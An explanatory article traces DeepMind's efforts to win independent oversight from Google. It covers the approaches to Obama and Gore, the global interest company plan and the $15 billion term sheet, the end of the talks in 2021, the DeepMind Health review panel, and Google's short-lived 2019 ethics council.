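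Obama was still president when the conference ended on January 8 and did not leave office until January 20, so he was in no position to join a company's board. He or someone on his staff could have expressed interest in a later role. Suleyman's phrase fits either case, since sounding a person out means asking, often indirectly, whether an offer would be welcome. Suleyman may have spoken to Obama, an aide or a mutual friend, and a polite reply would not have been a commitment.

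His remark about Gore is even weaker evidence, because a person can be mentioned as a candidate without having been contacted. Kane, by contrast, was at the meeting. She evidently knew Suleyman and was willing to meet Google's top lawyer with him, but that does not mean she agreed to serve.

Suleyman was also negotiating, and he wanted Walker to believe that serious people were interested in the board, so he had reason to make their interest sound firm. The founders had bargained this way before. Mallaby said in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis went to dinner with Mark Zuckerberg during the sale of DeepMind mainly to have a "plan B" and make Google move faster. This doesn't show that Suleyman was exaggerating, but it makes his remark weaker evidence than a letter from Obama's office would be.

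### Olson's stronger version

Olson goes further in *Supremacy*, writing that the founders invited Obama, as well as a former vice president and a former head of the CIA, to become trustees, and that a well-informed source told her several agreed. The word "invited" comes from the Lithuanian edition, whose translator may have strengthened her original wording. She used a looser phrase when speaking English to Hendrix (2024) in *The Race for AI Supremacy*, saying that the founders "reached out to people like Barack Obama and Al Gore". She said they also approached academics and UN figures, and that some candidates "even agreed to be on this board".

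The interview names the former vice president, whom the book leaves unnamed, but not the people who agreed. They could include Obama, though the remark does not establish that.

| Person | Mallaby's account | Olson's book | Olson to Hendrix | Public statement about the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | Suleyman said he had sounded him out | Invited | "Reached out to" | None known |
| Al Gore | Suleyman mentioned him | Perhaps the unnamed former vice president | "Reached out to" | None known |
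| Angela Kane | Suleyman introduced her in person | Not named | Perhaps one of the people connected with the UN | None known |

The two journalists' similar accounts may both rely on the same few people from DeepMind's side, perhaps even on Suleyman, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Olson is also less exact in conversation than in print. On Keen On America, she dated Google's purchase of DeepMind to 2015, a year late, and said that the ethics board Google had promised "never actually happened", although it had met at SpaceX.

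Someone at DeepMind probably approached Obama or people close to him. An approach to Gore is plausible, and if Mallaby is right, Kane had some contact with the project. Nobody has published an invitation or a reply. The claim that some candidates accepted comes from one anonymous source, and there is no report that Obama or Gore was among them.

Gore later endorsed Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave*, first published in 2023, calling the author's insight "as a technologist, entrepreneur and visionary" essential. The endorsement suggests that the two were on good terms six years after Asilomar, but it doesn't indicate whether Gore had agreed to oversee DeepMind.

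### What famous names could do for the board

A disagreement with Hassabis about safety led Suleyman to look for politicians and diplomats. Olson reports that Hassabis imagined DeepMind would stop improving its systems as it approached AGI and call in the world's best scientists to study them, "like the Avengers". One of his candidates was the mathematician Terence Tao. Suleyman thought this relied too much on numbers and theory. He believed that AI would be safe only if people governed it, and he worried about job losses so large that a crowd with pitchforks might march on DeepMind's offices at King's Cross.

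Public figures could offer credibility. People outside DeepMind had no way to judge whether its systems were safe, and might have trusted a former president more than three founders and their employer. Public figures also had more experience than anyone at DeepMind of bargaining with hostile governments about dangerous technology, which would have been useful if several countries had come to compete over AGI. Obama's government had negotiated limits on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015, and Kane had gone to Damascus in 2013 to obtain access for UN inspectors investigating chemical weapons.

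Figures like Obama and Gore were useful in the negotiation mainly because they are embarrassing to turn away. A company that publicly rejected oversight by Obama would look as if it had something to hide. But this pressure works only if the candidate has agreed to serve and the public knows it. The talks were secret, and at Asilomar neither man had publicly accepted anything, so Walker could have refused both without anyone outside the room finding out.

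Agreeing to the plan would also have been a political risk for Google. Donald Trump was about to become president, and the company would have been giving his predecessor a role in its most sensitive research. The two politicians whose names are known were both Democrats. The unnamed former head of the CIA raises another difficulty, because the founders had insisted on a ban on military use and the agency had spent years killing people with drones.

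None of these candidates knew much about the technology. In October 2016 a report from Obama's White House put general AI at least decades away and advised that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. Overseers have to notice when a manager's explanation leaves something out, even if they can't write the software themselves, but a person new to the field would depend on the laboratory's staff for nearly everything.

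A former president would also have had little time for the board, with a memoir to write, a foundation to run and many invitations to answer. He might have had enough time for a board that met twice a year to discuss principles, but not to read safety reports, question researchers and follow a training run. Assistants unknown to the public would probably have done the actual oversight.

These public figures also had no mandate. Americans had twice elected Obama president, and that authority ended with his term. He would have held his seat on DeepMind's board because the company's founders liked the idea and its owner consented. The founders spoke of AGI as a matter for all of humanity, but people outside the United States had never voted for him. Kane, a former UN official, came closer to representing the world, but no government had sent her to Asilomar.

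Gore was also an awkward choice because of his long-standing ties to the technology industry. He became a senior adviser to Google in 2001, joined Apple's board in 2003 and became a partner in 2007 at Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm that had been one of Google's first large investors. In 2017 he was still a director of Apple, so he owed a fiduciary duty to a company that was developing its own AI. He might have been a fair-minded trustee, but DeepMind's experience with Musk had given it reason to be wary of overseers with competing interests.

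Christiana Figueres, who had led the UN's climate secretariat during the Paris negotiations, did accept a role at DeepMind in 2017. The database LittleSis lists her as a fellow there. The fellowship was in DeepMind's new research group on the social effects of AI and gave her no vote on what the company built.

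## The global interest company and the end of the talks, 2016 to 2021

Trustees as famous as Obama and Gore could have done little at an ordinary Google subsidiary, because Google could dismiss its directors. DeepMind's founders therefore wanted to pair the new board with a new kind of company, which they called a global interest company, though Olson called it a "general interest corporation" on Keen On America. It would follow a written charter rather than answer to shareholders. Legally, it would be a company limited by guarantee, a British form that has no shares and, when nonprofits use it, pays no dividends.

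### A company nobody could buy

Many British charities, clubs and professional bodies take this form. They have members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay a fixed sum, often £1, towards the company's debts if it fails. The members, who normally have one vote each, can remove the directors. The company may make a profit, but its constitution usually forbids paying it to members. DeepMind could have kept selling its work to Google and spent the income on the purposes in its charter.

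Google gained control of DeepMind in 2014 by buying its shares. A global interest company would have had no shares, so no one could have bought control that way, and no investor could have pressed the directors for a dividend or a higher share price. If the charter put the public good ahead of money, the directors could also have turned down a profitable release without breaching their legal duty.

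But most of the protection depends on who the members are, which the form does not determine. The Companies Act rule that lets a majority remove directors also applies to companies without shares. If Alphabet had been the only member, it could have controlled a global interest company as easily as any other subsidiary. If the members had been the six trustees in Olson's account, Google would have lost that power, but nobody outside the group could have removed a bad trustee. The trustees could also have rewritten the charter, because the Act allows any change that every member supports, even to parts of the constitution that a British company has made hard to amend.

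An outside enforcer would have made the charter safer. If DeepMind had become a charity, the Charity Commission would have supervised it, but a charity that reserved its best inventions for one corporation would have struggled to show that it served the public. Britain also has the community interest company, whose name resembles DeepMind's "global interest company". Community interest companies have a regulator and an "asset lock", which limits how far they can give away their property or pay it out to investors.

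None of these forms protects a company from its funders. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway tracks, was a company limited by guarantee with members drawn from the public. The government, which financed much of its work, ended the public members' role in 2015 and left the transport secretary as the sole member. An independent DeepMind would have depended on Google for money and probably for computing power. It would also have had no shares to offer its researchers, while Google and Facebook could pay them in stock.

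### The plan to leave Google

The founders also considered leaving without Google's consent. In Mallaby's account, they aimed to raise $5 billion for a breakaway. Reid Hoffman, who had been at the SpaceX meeting, committed $1 billion. Joe Tsai, a co-founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, refused. Hoffman's pledge did not oblige Google to let DeepMind go, so some summaries are wrong to call it a $1 billion "exit clause".

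Hoffman was an awkward ally. According to Mallaby's history, he and Musk had double-crossed Hassabis over OpenAI. He had also sold LinkedIn to Microsoft in 2016 and joined Microsoft's board the following year. If DeepMind had left Google with his help, it would have owed a great deal to a director of one of Google's main competitors.

His pledge covered a fifth of the $5 billion target. Even the full amount would have covered DeepMind's expenses for less than five and a half years at their 2019 level, which was £717 million according to TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021). DeepMind spent less in 2017, when it lost £302.2 million on revenue of £54.4 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*. Those figures imply costs of about £357 million, which $5 billion would have covered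 for almost eleven years at that year's exchange rate. An independent DeepMind might also have paid more for computing power than it did inside Google.

It is also hard to see what the investors would have received. If the new company had no shares, they could have lent or donated money to it, but not owned part of it. A few very rich people might give $1 billion to a cause, but Hoffman's pledge is little evidence that others would. OpenAI, which announced $1 billion in commitments in 2015, eventually collected about $130 million in donations.

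The founders' own advisers doubted that the plan would work, and the legal obstacles were serious:

- **Intellectual property.** Under British law, an employer normally owns what its employees invent or write as part of their jobs. AlphaGo and the rest of DeepMind's software would have stayed with Google, and the founders would have had to rebuild from published papers and what they knew.
- **Non-compete clauses.** English courts enforce these only when they are reasonable in length and scope, so they would probably have delayed the researchers by months rather than years. But a laboratory that has to pay its staff to sit at home for months can fall behind.
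- **Employment contracts.** Senior staff owe their employer loyalty while they still work there, and organising a mass departure can breach that duty. In 2010 the High Court found the brokerage BGC liable for conspiring to recruit a team of brokers from its rival Tullett Prebon.

DeepMind also owed Google money. BNN Bloomberg reported that DeepMind's 2018 accounts showed £1.04 billion of debt due within a year, including an £883 million loan from its owner. The founders could have left that debt behind by resigning and starting a new company, but they would have given up everything DeepMind owned.

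The threat to take DeepMind out of Google was therefore weak. A threat by the founders and their best researchers to resign was more credible, because Google could keep the patents but could not make anyone work for it. Google also had reason to avoid a fight with people it might want to work with again. In 2026 its longtime chief scientist Jeff Dean left with three other prominent researchers to start an independent public benefit corporation, and Google agreed to invest in it and be its cloud provider, according to Axios. But Dean was starting a new company, while DeepMind's founders wanted to take an existing laboratory away from Google.

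### The announcement at Aviemore

The two sides then worked on a compromise that separated DeepMind's research from its applied work. This suited both in principle, because Google wanted the applied work for its products and the founders worried mainly about research that might lead to AGI. But the two kinds of work were hard to separate. WaveNet, a speech generator that DeepMind published as research in 2016, was producing the voice of Google's digital assistant a year later. If AGI came from the same research as a better assistant, the two companies would have had to decide whether it counted as research or applied work.

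In June 2017 the founders took DeepMind's staff to Aviemore, a resort in the Scottish Highlands, and told them DeepMind would become a separate organisation. "The staff loved it," Olson said on Keen On America. Google later redrafted the terms, so the founders had announced a deal that Google still considered open.

The announcement put some pressure on Google, because hundreds of researchers now expected independence and might leave if they didn't get it. But it also gave them a reason to stay. As long as the talks continued, they could hope to get independence without resigning, and Google could sustain that hope by sending back another draft. The founders also had reason to wait, since breaking away made little sense while Google appeared to be agreeing to a separation.

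### Fifteen billion dollars over ten years

The plan was presented to Alphabet's board in 2018. Google also signed a term sheet promising the new organisation $15 billion in funding over ten years. Olson reports the same sum and calls it "a kind of endowment". The term sheet is probably the document that Hassabis told colleagues Pichai had personally signed.

The promised $1.5 billion a year was worth about £1.1 billion at the exchange rate of the time. DeepMind spent £780 million in 2020, so Google was offering to pay for a considerably larger laboratory than the one it owned. The sum was about a twentieth of Alphabet's profit in 2018, so Google could easily afford it.

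The offer was less secure than the word "endowment" suggests. A university already holds its endowment, so it can ignore a donor who changes his mind. DeepMind would have received its $15 billion over a decade, which would have given it a strong reason not to offend Google. The sum also looks small now. OpenAI projected losses of $14 billion for 2026 alone, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). To compete with OpenAI, an independent DeepMind would have needed more money from Google or another company.

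Google may have signed the term sheet in good faith. Page still ran Alphabet in 2018, he had long supported DeepMind's independence, and a company does not usually take a plan to its board if it has already decided to drop it. Google may also have signed because a term sheet committed it to little and could keep the founders from leaving. Both could be true, since Page and Pichai may have had different reasons.

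### Why the signature did not bind Google

Term sheets normally leave both sides free to withdraw until they sign the full contract, and English courts are particularly reluctant to intervene before then. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords held that a bare agreement to negotiate in good faith was unenforceable, because each side must be free to pursue its own interests and walk away.

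Delaware's courts are more willing to hold companies to such promises. In 2013 the state's Supreme Court ruled against SIGA, a drug company that had contracted to negotiate in good faith with PharmAthene on the basis of a term sheet marked as non-binding. SIGA then demanded much better terms for itself, and the court held that PharmAthene could recover the profits it had expected from the deal. A similar clause might have given DeepMind a claim for damages.

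But Google could have stopped its own subsidiary from suing, so the founders needed promises made to them personally, as with the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. They could also have asked for terms that would make Google lose something by withdrawing, such as a large cancellation fee or the transfer of the patents and the first year's money to the new company before the rest of the contract was ready. These terms would have been worth more to the founders than a bigger headline figure.

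### What each side could do without the other

Google could do without an agreement indefinitely. It already owned DeepMind's research, employed its staff and could use its inventions. It also had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain, which had developed much of the technology in Google's products. DeepMind's founders wanted to change this arrangement, but it stayed in place while the talks continued.

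The founders could resign, but they could not take the laboratory with them. Their position was probably strongest in 2016 and 2017, after AlphaGo had made DeepMind famous and while Page was still in charge, and they spent those years negotiating. By the time Google withdrew, Suleyman had left DeepMind. Page had handed Alphabet over in December 2019 to Pichai, who already ran Google and had opposed the plan in 2016. Olson said on Keen On America that Hassabis had lost his link to the top person at Google.

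DeepMind's finances were also becoming harder to separate from Google's:

| Year | Revenue | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54.4 million | Loss of £302.2 million | The founders announce a separation at Aviemore |
| 2018 | £102.8 million | Loss of £470.2 million | Alphabet's board hears the plan |
| 2019 | £265.5 million | Loss of £476.6 million | Google waives a £1.1 billion loan; Page steps down |
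| 2020 | £826.2 million | Profit of £44 million | DeepMind makes its first profit |

The loan that Google waived was almost three times the £400 million purchase price given in Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (2020). Without the waiver, an independent DeepMind would have started out deeply in debt. DeepMind needed the waiver because it could not cover its own costs. Its accounts for both 2018 and 2019 relied on a promise of support for at least one more year, which is common for a subsidiary that loses money. During this time, its founders were waiting for a ten-year commitment.

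DeepMind's profit in 2020 did not make it more independent, because Google could have turned that profit back into a loss by paying DeepMind less. DeepMind's revenue came from a service agreement with another company in the group, and its only customers were Alphabet and its subsidiaries, according to TechTalks. A source told CNBC that the income depended on what Alphabet chose to pay for internal services, which "can be entirely arbitrary", as quoted in ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*.

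### The end of the talks

Google called off the talks on a more autonomous structure for DeepMind, and in April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story on May 21 in an article by Olson, which is excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. According to people familiar with the plans, the founders had wanted a legal structure used by nonprofits because they thought no single corporation should control powerful AI. Olson later said on Keen On America that the vast majority of DeepMind's staff were "very, very disappointed". Hassabis stayed and later came to favour personal influence rather than a board.

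Google told DeepMind that nonprofit status made no sense given how much money Google had put into the company, according to techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. DeepMind did not publicly criticise the decision. A spokesperson said the company had explored different structures "within the Alphabet group" over the years and still had "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

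That statement plays down what the founders had asked for. They wanted to take control of AGI away from Alphabet, but a structure "within the Alphabet group" sounds like an internal reorganisation. The spokesperson also used "autonomy" in a narrower sense. DeepMind's managers could still choose projects and run the laboratory day to day, but Google could overrule them on the decisions the proposed board was meant to control.

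Google objected to losing ownership. In November 2021, about six months after the talks ended, Alphabet created a drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, from DeepMind's work (Kahn, 2021, *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery*). Hassabis ran both companies. Isomorphic had the separate company status that DeepMind had wanted in 2015, but it stayed inside Alphabet, and its purpose was to develop drugs rather than to keep AGI out of Google's control.

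### Google's case

Google had a good financial argument for keeping control of DeepMind. DeepMind lost almost £1.25 billion between 2017 and 2019, and Google covered the losses while the laboratory worked on problems with no obvious commercial use. Axios points out that Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists do this research without worrying much about revenue. The founders had also chosen to sell the company, for a large price. They used Google's money to make it far more valuable, then asked Google to give up control and pay another $15 billion.

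Alphabet's directors also had to consider their own shareholders. A company without shares could not have given Alphabet a stake in return for its money. The directors could have defended the deal if DeepMind had licensed its technology to Google on good terms, and Page and Brin held enough votes to protect directors who agreed to it. But by 2021 Google expected to use AI in nearly all its products, and a licence was a poor substitute for owning the laboratory because DeepMind might have refused to license the system Google needed most.

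It is also unclear why the founders' board would have made better decisions. The trustees would have answered to no voters, and perhaps to no regulator. Google, as a large public company, at least had to deal with shareholders, journalists and governments, and releasing something dangerous could have damaged its reputation.

Still, Google's stated reason does not address the founders' main concern. They had made independent oversight a condition of the sale, so Google knew when it bought DeepMind that they did not want it to control AGI alone. Spending more on the research did not remove that condition. The costs were not a surprise either, since Google had seen DeepMind's accounts every year and had still signed a term sheet worth $15 billion. By 2021, AI had become more valuable to Google, and a different person was running Alphabet. A more complete explanation would have been that Google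 no longer wanted to give away something it needed.

Google rejected the separation and chose a board of its own executives. It could still have accepted a board of outsiders with a veto over AGI, which would have barely constrained the company until DeepMind came close to building AGI.

### The Advanced Technology Review Council

On the same call, Hassabis said that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and how it was applied. Olson identified this board on Twitter as the Advanced Technology Review Council. The council had been making decisions since at least 2018, so Google had not created it for DeepMind. The talks, which had begun with a plan to move DeepMind out of Google, ended with DeepMind's work going through Google's own review process.

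The council is the top level of a three-level system, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). Specialists within the product teams handle most questions, and a central team and several committees take the harder ones. The council hears the most difficult cases and sets policies that affect several products. Senior product, research and business executives serve on it in rotation. They apply Google's AI Principles, a list of commitments from 2018 that included a promise not to build weapons.

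This system has stopped some products. In 2018 the council backed a Google Cloud proposal not to sell general-purpose facial recognition, although Google saw potential business in it. The council later allowed a much narrower tool that recognises celebrities. In 2019 a lower-level Cloud committee decided against building a product to judge people's creditworthiness, because it might discriminate by race or gender. Another Cloud committee reviews unusual deals with customers, and all four of its executives have to agree, so any one of them can hold up a deal. A single independent member of the nine-seat board could not have done that under majority voting.

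The council's 2021 ruling on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, was more relevant to AGI. The council let research continue "cautiously" but said that Google should not launch any such model without a full review under the AI Principles. This restriction also suited Google's business. Olson said on Keen On America that Google held back its chatbots partly because people might use them instead of its search engine, and partly because toxic responses could damage its reputation. Because the ruling protected Google's main source of income, it is poor evidence that the council would oppose the company when safety and profit conflict. The facial recognition decision is better evidence, although the product was a small part of Google's business.

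DeepMind's founders had wanted people who could refuse Google, but the council's members worked for Google, which could promote them, replace them or rewrite the principles they applied. They probably knew more about the technology than a former president would have, but that knowledge would not help if Google's leaders were determined to release a system.

DeepMind remained an ordinary company. In its accounts for 2023, it says it supplies research and development to other companies in the group, and gives its mission as building AI "responsibly to benefit humanity". The mission appears in a report by the directors, whereas a global interest company would have written it into its charter. A year later, the directors reported that they had acted to promote the company's long-term success, which is the usual duty under section 172 of the Companies Act.

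Google also changed the review system when it wanted to. In January 2024 the Responsible Innovation team, the central group on the system's second level, lost its leader and began restructuring, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A Google spokesperson said the team's work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

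## Two outside panels that Google closed: DeepMind Health and the 2019 AI ethics council

While DeepMind's founders were negotiating over who would control AGI, two groups of outsiders took on narrower oversight roles. Between 2016 and 2018, independent reviewers examined DeepMind's health business and published their findings. In March 2019, Google appointed eight people to advise it on AI in general, then dismissed them nine days later, before their first meeting. Both groups dealt with ordinary products, such as a hospital app and facial recognition, so Google risked much less by listening to them than it would have with AGI.

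### The reviewers of DeepMind Health

DeepMind set up its health division in February 2016 to work with Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Its main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted doctors and nurses when a blood test pointed to acute kidney injury, which often causes no early symptoms. Streams used a standard NHS formula rather than AI, though DeepMind hoped to add AI later. In separate research projects, the division trained AI to read eye scans and plan radiotherapy.

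Suleyman announced the Independent Review Panel along with the division and chose its nine members himself. He wrote in a foreword to the panel's first report that he wanted people who could be "angry and critical" and would "yell at us". Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, said he had written those words before reading the report.

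Only one of the nine, Julian Huppert, was a former politician. He had been the Liberal Democrat MP for Cambridge until 2015, and the other members elected him chair. Matthew Taylor had run Tony Blair's policy unit, and Mike Bracken had led the British government's digital service. Richard Horton edited the medical journal *The Lancet*, Donal O'Donoghue had been the NHS's "kidney tsar", and Eileen Burbidge was a venture capitalist. The others were Sir John Tooke, a medical academic; Elisabeth Buggins, who had chaired NHS bodies; and Martin Bromiley, an airline pilot who campaigned for patient safety.

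In May 2016 Suleyman promised that the reviewers would have no contract, no pay and complete freedom to speak publicly, The Guardian reported. He kept that promise at first. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) wrote that its members had signed a pledge instead of a secrecy agreement and could talk freely to the press. They ran their own secretariat, read unredacted contracts and hired experts without asking DeepMind's permission. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. DeepMind gave them £50,000 for the first year, and when they spent £59,315 it agreed to increase the budget. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, director of the Royal Statistical Society, urged other companies with sensitive data to follow the example.

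The panel therefore had good access to information and its own money, but it could not stop a product or remove a manager. It also had limited control over its membership. Under rules agreed in 2018, the chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, but Suleyman, as DeepMind's head of applied AI, would make the final decision. By that year the reviewers had concluded that unpaid work favoured people whose employers would donate their time, and they proposed an honorarium of £6,157 a year, with more for the chair. They also agreed to give DeepMind five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report.

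The honorarium was too small to influence many opinions. DeepMind's power over appointments was a more serious weakness, though there is no sign that the company used it to get rid of critics. The three people who joined in 2018 included David Lock, a barrister who had been a Labour MP and a junior minister.

### The Royal Free data

The panel's first big controversy was over a transfer of patient data that took place before the panel existed. In October and November 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust in London, sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients, covering five years, so that it could test Streams. *New Scientist* drew attention to the arrangement in April 2016. The original agreement was between the hospital and Google UK, which made it harder for DeepMind to persuade patients that Google had nothing to do with their records. The two sides replaced it in November 2016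 with a stricter agreement that named DeepMind.

The reviewers asked Peter Wainman, a lawyer at Mills & Reeve, whether DeepMind had broken the law. The answer depended largely on whether DeepMind was a data controller, which decides how to use personal information, or a data processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. Wainman concluded that DeepMind was only a processor and found no evidence that it had breached its contract or patients' confidence. The reviewers accepted his conclusions, treated any remaining legal problem as the hospital's responsibility and declined to comment on it further.

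On July 3, 2017, two days before the panel's report came out, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act. The hospital had not adequately told patients that it would use their records in the test, according to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) reports that the hospital breached at least four of the Act's principles.

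The hospital signed an undertaking to change its practices but paid no fine. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) explains that a fine required a breach of a kind likely to cause substantial damage or distress, which would have been hard to show. An audit published in 2018 by the law firm Linklaters found that the hospital's use of Streams at the time was lawful but recommended improvements.

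The ruling was consistent with Wainman's opinion, since the regulator also held the hospital responsible as the controller. But the panel had no authority to examine the Royal Free, so it could investigate only DeepMind's side of their arrangement. DeepMind criticized itself more harshly than its reviewers had. It said it had underestimated the rules on patient data and people's fears about a technology company working in health care, and added, "We got that wrong".

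The reviewers also depended on other people's technical knowledge. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind applied AI to medical records. They dealt with this partly by hiring specialists, including a security firm, First Base Technologies, which tested the app and the data centre and found eleven weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity.

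### What the reviewers wrote in June 2018

The second report by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) appeared a few months after the news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The reviewers wrote that it was "hardly surprising that the public should question the motivations" of a company so closely linked to Google. They wanted DeepMind Health to explain publicly how it meant to make money.

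The reviewers found no plan to sell patients' data or use it for advertising, and the contracts they read clearly restricted its use. But they could think of several other business models. The division might accept losses in Britain and make its profits abroad, promote Google's other services, such as cloud storage, or even be a charitable venture. DeepMind had discussed these questions with them in detail but left some unanswered.

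The reviewers then asked whether anyone could rely on DeepMind's promises. DeepMind had stated on its website that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", yet its breast cancer project was going to use Google's cloud. The reviewers accepted that the cloud was secure and asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what "connected" meant. They also asked what would happen if Alphabet ordered the division to do something it had promised not to do, or if a new chief executive abandoned its voluntary commitments. "Could this all be ended?" they wrote. They recommended that DeepMind Health find ways to make its separation from Alphabet more durable.

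The reviewers also drew up twelve principles, on matters from privacy and reasonable profit to fair employment, and DeepMind agreed to let them judge it against these every year. One principle required DeepMind's software to work with competitors' systems, because the reviewers worried that hospitals might become unable to switch suppliers.

Most of the remaining pages are practical, and many are complimentary. The reviewers praised DeepMind's work with patients as its most improved area and wrote that Streams set a high standard for ease of use. They noted that DeepMind had followed their recommendation to add a warning for lost wifi. They also objected that DeepMind paid patient advisers in Marks & Spencer vouchers instead of cash, which put the poorest at a disadvantage.

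The press was more interested in the panel's recommendation about profit. BloombergQuint's headline was *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018). DeepMind's public reply was friendly. King (2018) wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the panel's "robust challenges make us better".

### How the panel ended

Five months later, Alphabet reorganised the division in the way the reviewers had worried about. On November 13, 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* (2018) that the Streams team would join Google, and said Google's size would help the app reach more patients. The company also decided to close the panel. A spokesperson quoted in BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* said the panel had been a governance structure for "a UK entity" and was unlikely to suit a global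 effort.

This was a reasonable argument for changing the panel but a poor one for closing it. The reviewers had written that their principles were not limited to Britain, and Google could have added members from other countries. The British hospitals also remained customers, and the original concern had been about their patients' data. Google could have argued more convincingly that once the division became part of a much larger unit, the reviewers would be dealing with managers who had never agreed to give them access.

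The Guardian's *Google 'betrays patient trust' with DeepMind Health move* (2018) reported that critics accused DeepMind of breaking its pledge to keep health data away from Google. The accusation went further than the evidence, since a team can change employers without anyone linking medical records to people's Google accounts, and the hospitals' contracts still restricted what the company could do with the records. But DeepMind had been asked in June to clarify this promise, and closing the panel removed the outsiders best placed to check it.

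In April 2019 Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, summarising *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the panel's members had questioned their access to information, the force of their recommendations and DeepMind's ability to stay independent of Google. In 2017 they had described their access as "almost unfettered", so either their access had since worsened or they had begun asking for things that DeepMind was less willing to show them.

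### Whether the reviewers were grandstanding

Mallaby presents the panel as a lesson in how outsiders protect their own reputations, and says Sergey Brin saw it the same way. Brin's opinion mattered because he would have held one of Alphabet's seats on the nine-seat board that the founders still hoped for. If a few unpaid reviewers of a kidney app had embarrassed the company, he had reason to fear that a former president on an AGI board could embarrass it more.

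The reviewers had an incentive not to appear too friendly to DeepMind, because they would have lost their main rewards, which were influence and a good name. They knew this, and wrote in 2017 that the public should not trust them if they became "uncritical cheerleaders". In their second report, they also complained about the taxes that technology companies pay and the harmful content on those companies' platforms, which a small health division could do nothing about.

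But the reports are a strange way to seek attention. In July 2017 the reviewers were completely free to talk to journalists about a scandal involving 1.6 million patients, and they published a legal opinion that largely cleared DeepMind. A year later, after raising questions about secret motives, they wrote that they did not believe DeepMind had a hidden agenda. They also discussed whether doctors could use the app while wearing surgical gloves. Even if some members enjoyed the publicity, their main warning was correct. They had asked whether Alphabet could undo the division's independence, and Alphabet did so within months.

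The other view is that public criticism was the panel's job. The panel had no veto, so DeepMind could have ignored private advice without consequence. Suleyman had asked for angry people, and DeepMind's *Independent Reviewers* (2017) conceded that the first year had "not been an easy ride" while calling the process a good one. The 2018 report fits this view well, since it lists the previous year's concerns, prints DeepMind's answer to each and assesses the progress.

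Publicity worked best on what DeepMind could easily change. DeepMind fixed features of the app, kept publishing its hospital contracts and expanded its work with patients. It did not secure its separation from Alphabet, its owner, and probably could not have, because the decision was Alphabet's.

Google's executives may also have distrusted the panel for a reason unrelated to vanity. Suleyman chose its members while he was trying to free DeepMind from Google's control, and in 2018 they recommended protecting DeepMind Health from that control. There is no evidence that he asked them to, but someone negotiating for Google could easily have thought they were on his side. Mallaby's own judgement also warrants some caution. According to a review of his book in The Wire, his admiration for Hassabis sometimes turns into advocacy, and he seems to have made up his mind about Suleyman.

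### Google appoints eight advisers

Kent Walker, the lawyer whom Suleyman had told about Obama at Asilomar two years earlier, announced Google's own panel on March 26, 2019. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council would consider some of the hardest questions raised by Google's AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. It would meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Members could share general lessons in their other work. Futurism reported that they were unpaid.

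| Member | Position in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Alessandro Acquisti | Economist and privacy researcher, Carnegie Mellon University |
| Bubacarr Bah | Mathematician, African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, South Africa |
| Joanna Bryson | AI researcher, University of Bath |
| William Burns | President of the Carnegie Endowment, former US deputy secretary of state |
| De Kai | Language technology researcher, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |
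| Luciano Floridi | Philosopher, University of Oxford |
| Dyan Gibbens | Chief executive of Trumbull, an automation company in energy and defence |
| Kay Coles James | President of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank |

Burns and James were the best-known public figures. Burns had been a diplomat for 33 years and later became director of the CIA under President Biden. James had worked for both Presidents Bush and for a Republican governor of Virginia, according to the biographies Google (2019) released.

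Google had told the members little about who else would serve. According to The Register (2019), Floridi said he had not known in advance who else would be on the council. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) recalled that an email "finally revealed" the names and that she had been too busy to look them up. If Google had shared the list earlier, members could have warned it about the coming argument or declined to join before the announcement.

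### The objections to James

Acquisti withdrew on March 30, writing that he did not believe this was "the right forum" for him to work on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI. On April 1, a group calling itself Googlers Against Transphobia published a letter demanding that Google remove James. By 5:30 p.m. New York time that day, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019).

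Eventually, 2,476 employees signed the letter, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019). That was about 2.5 per cent of Alphabet's workforce. More than 300 outside experts and campaigners also signed, according to Common Dreams (2019).

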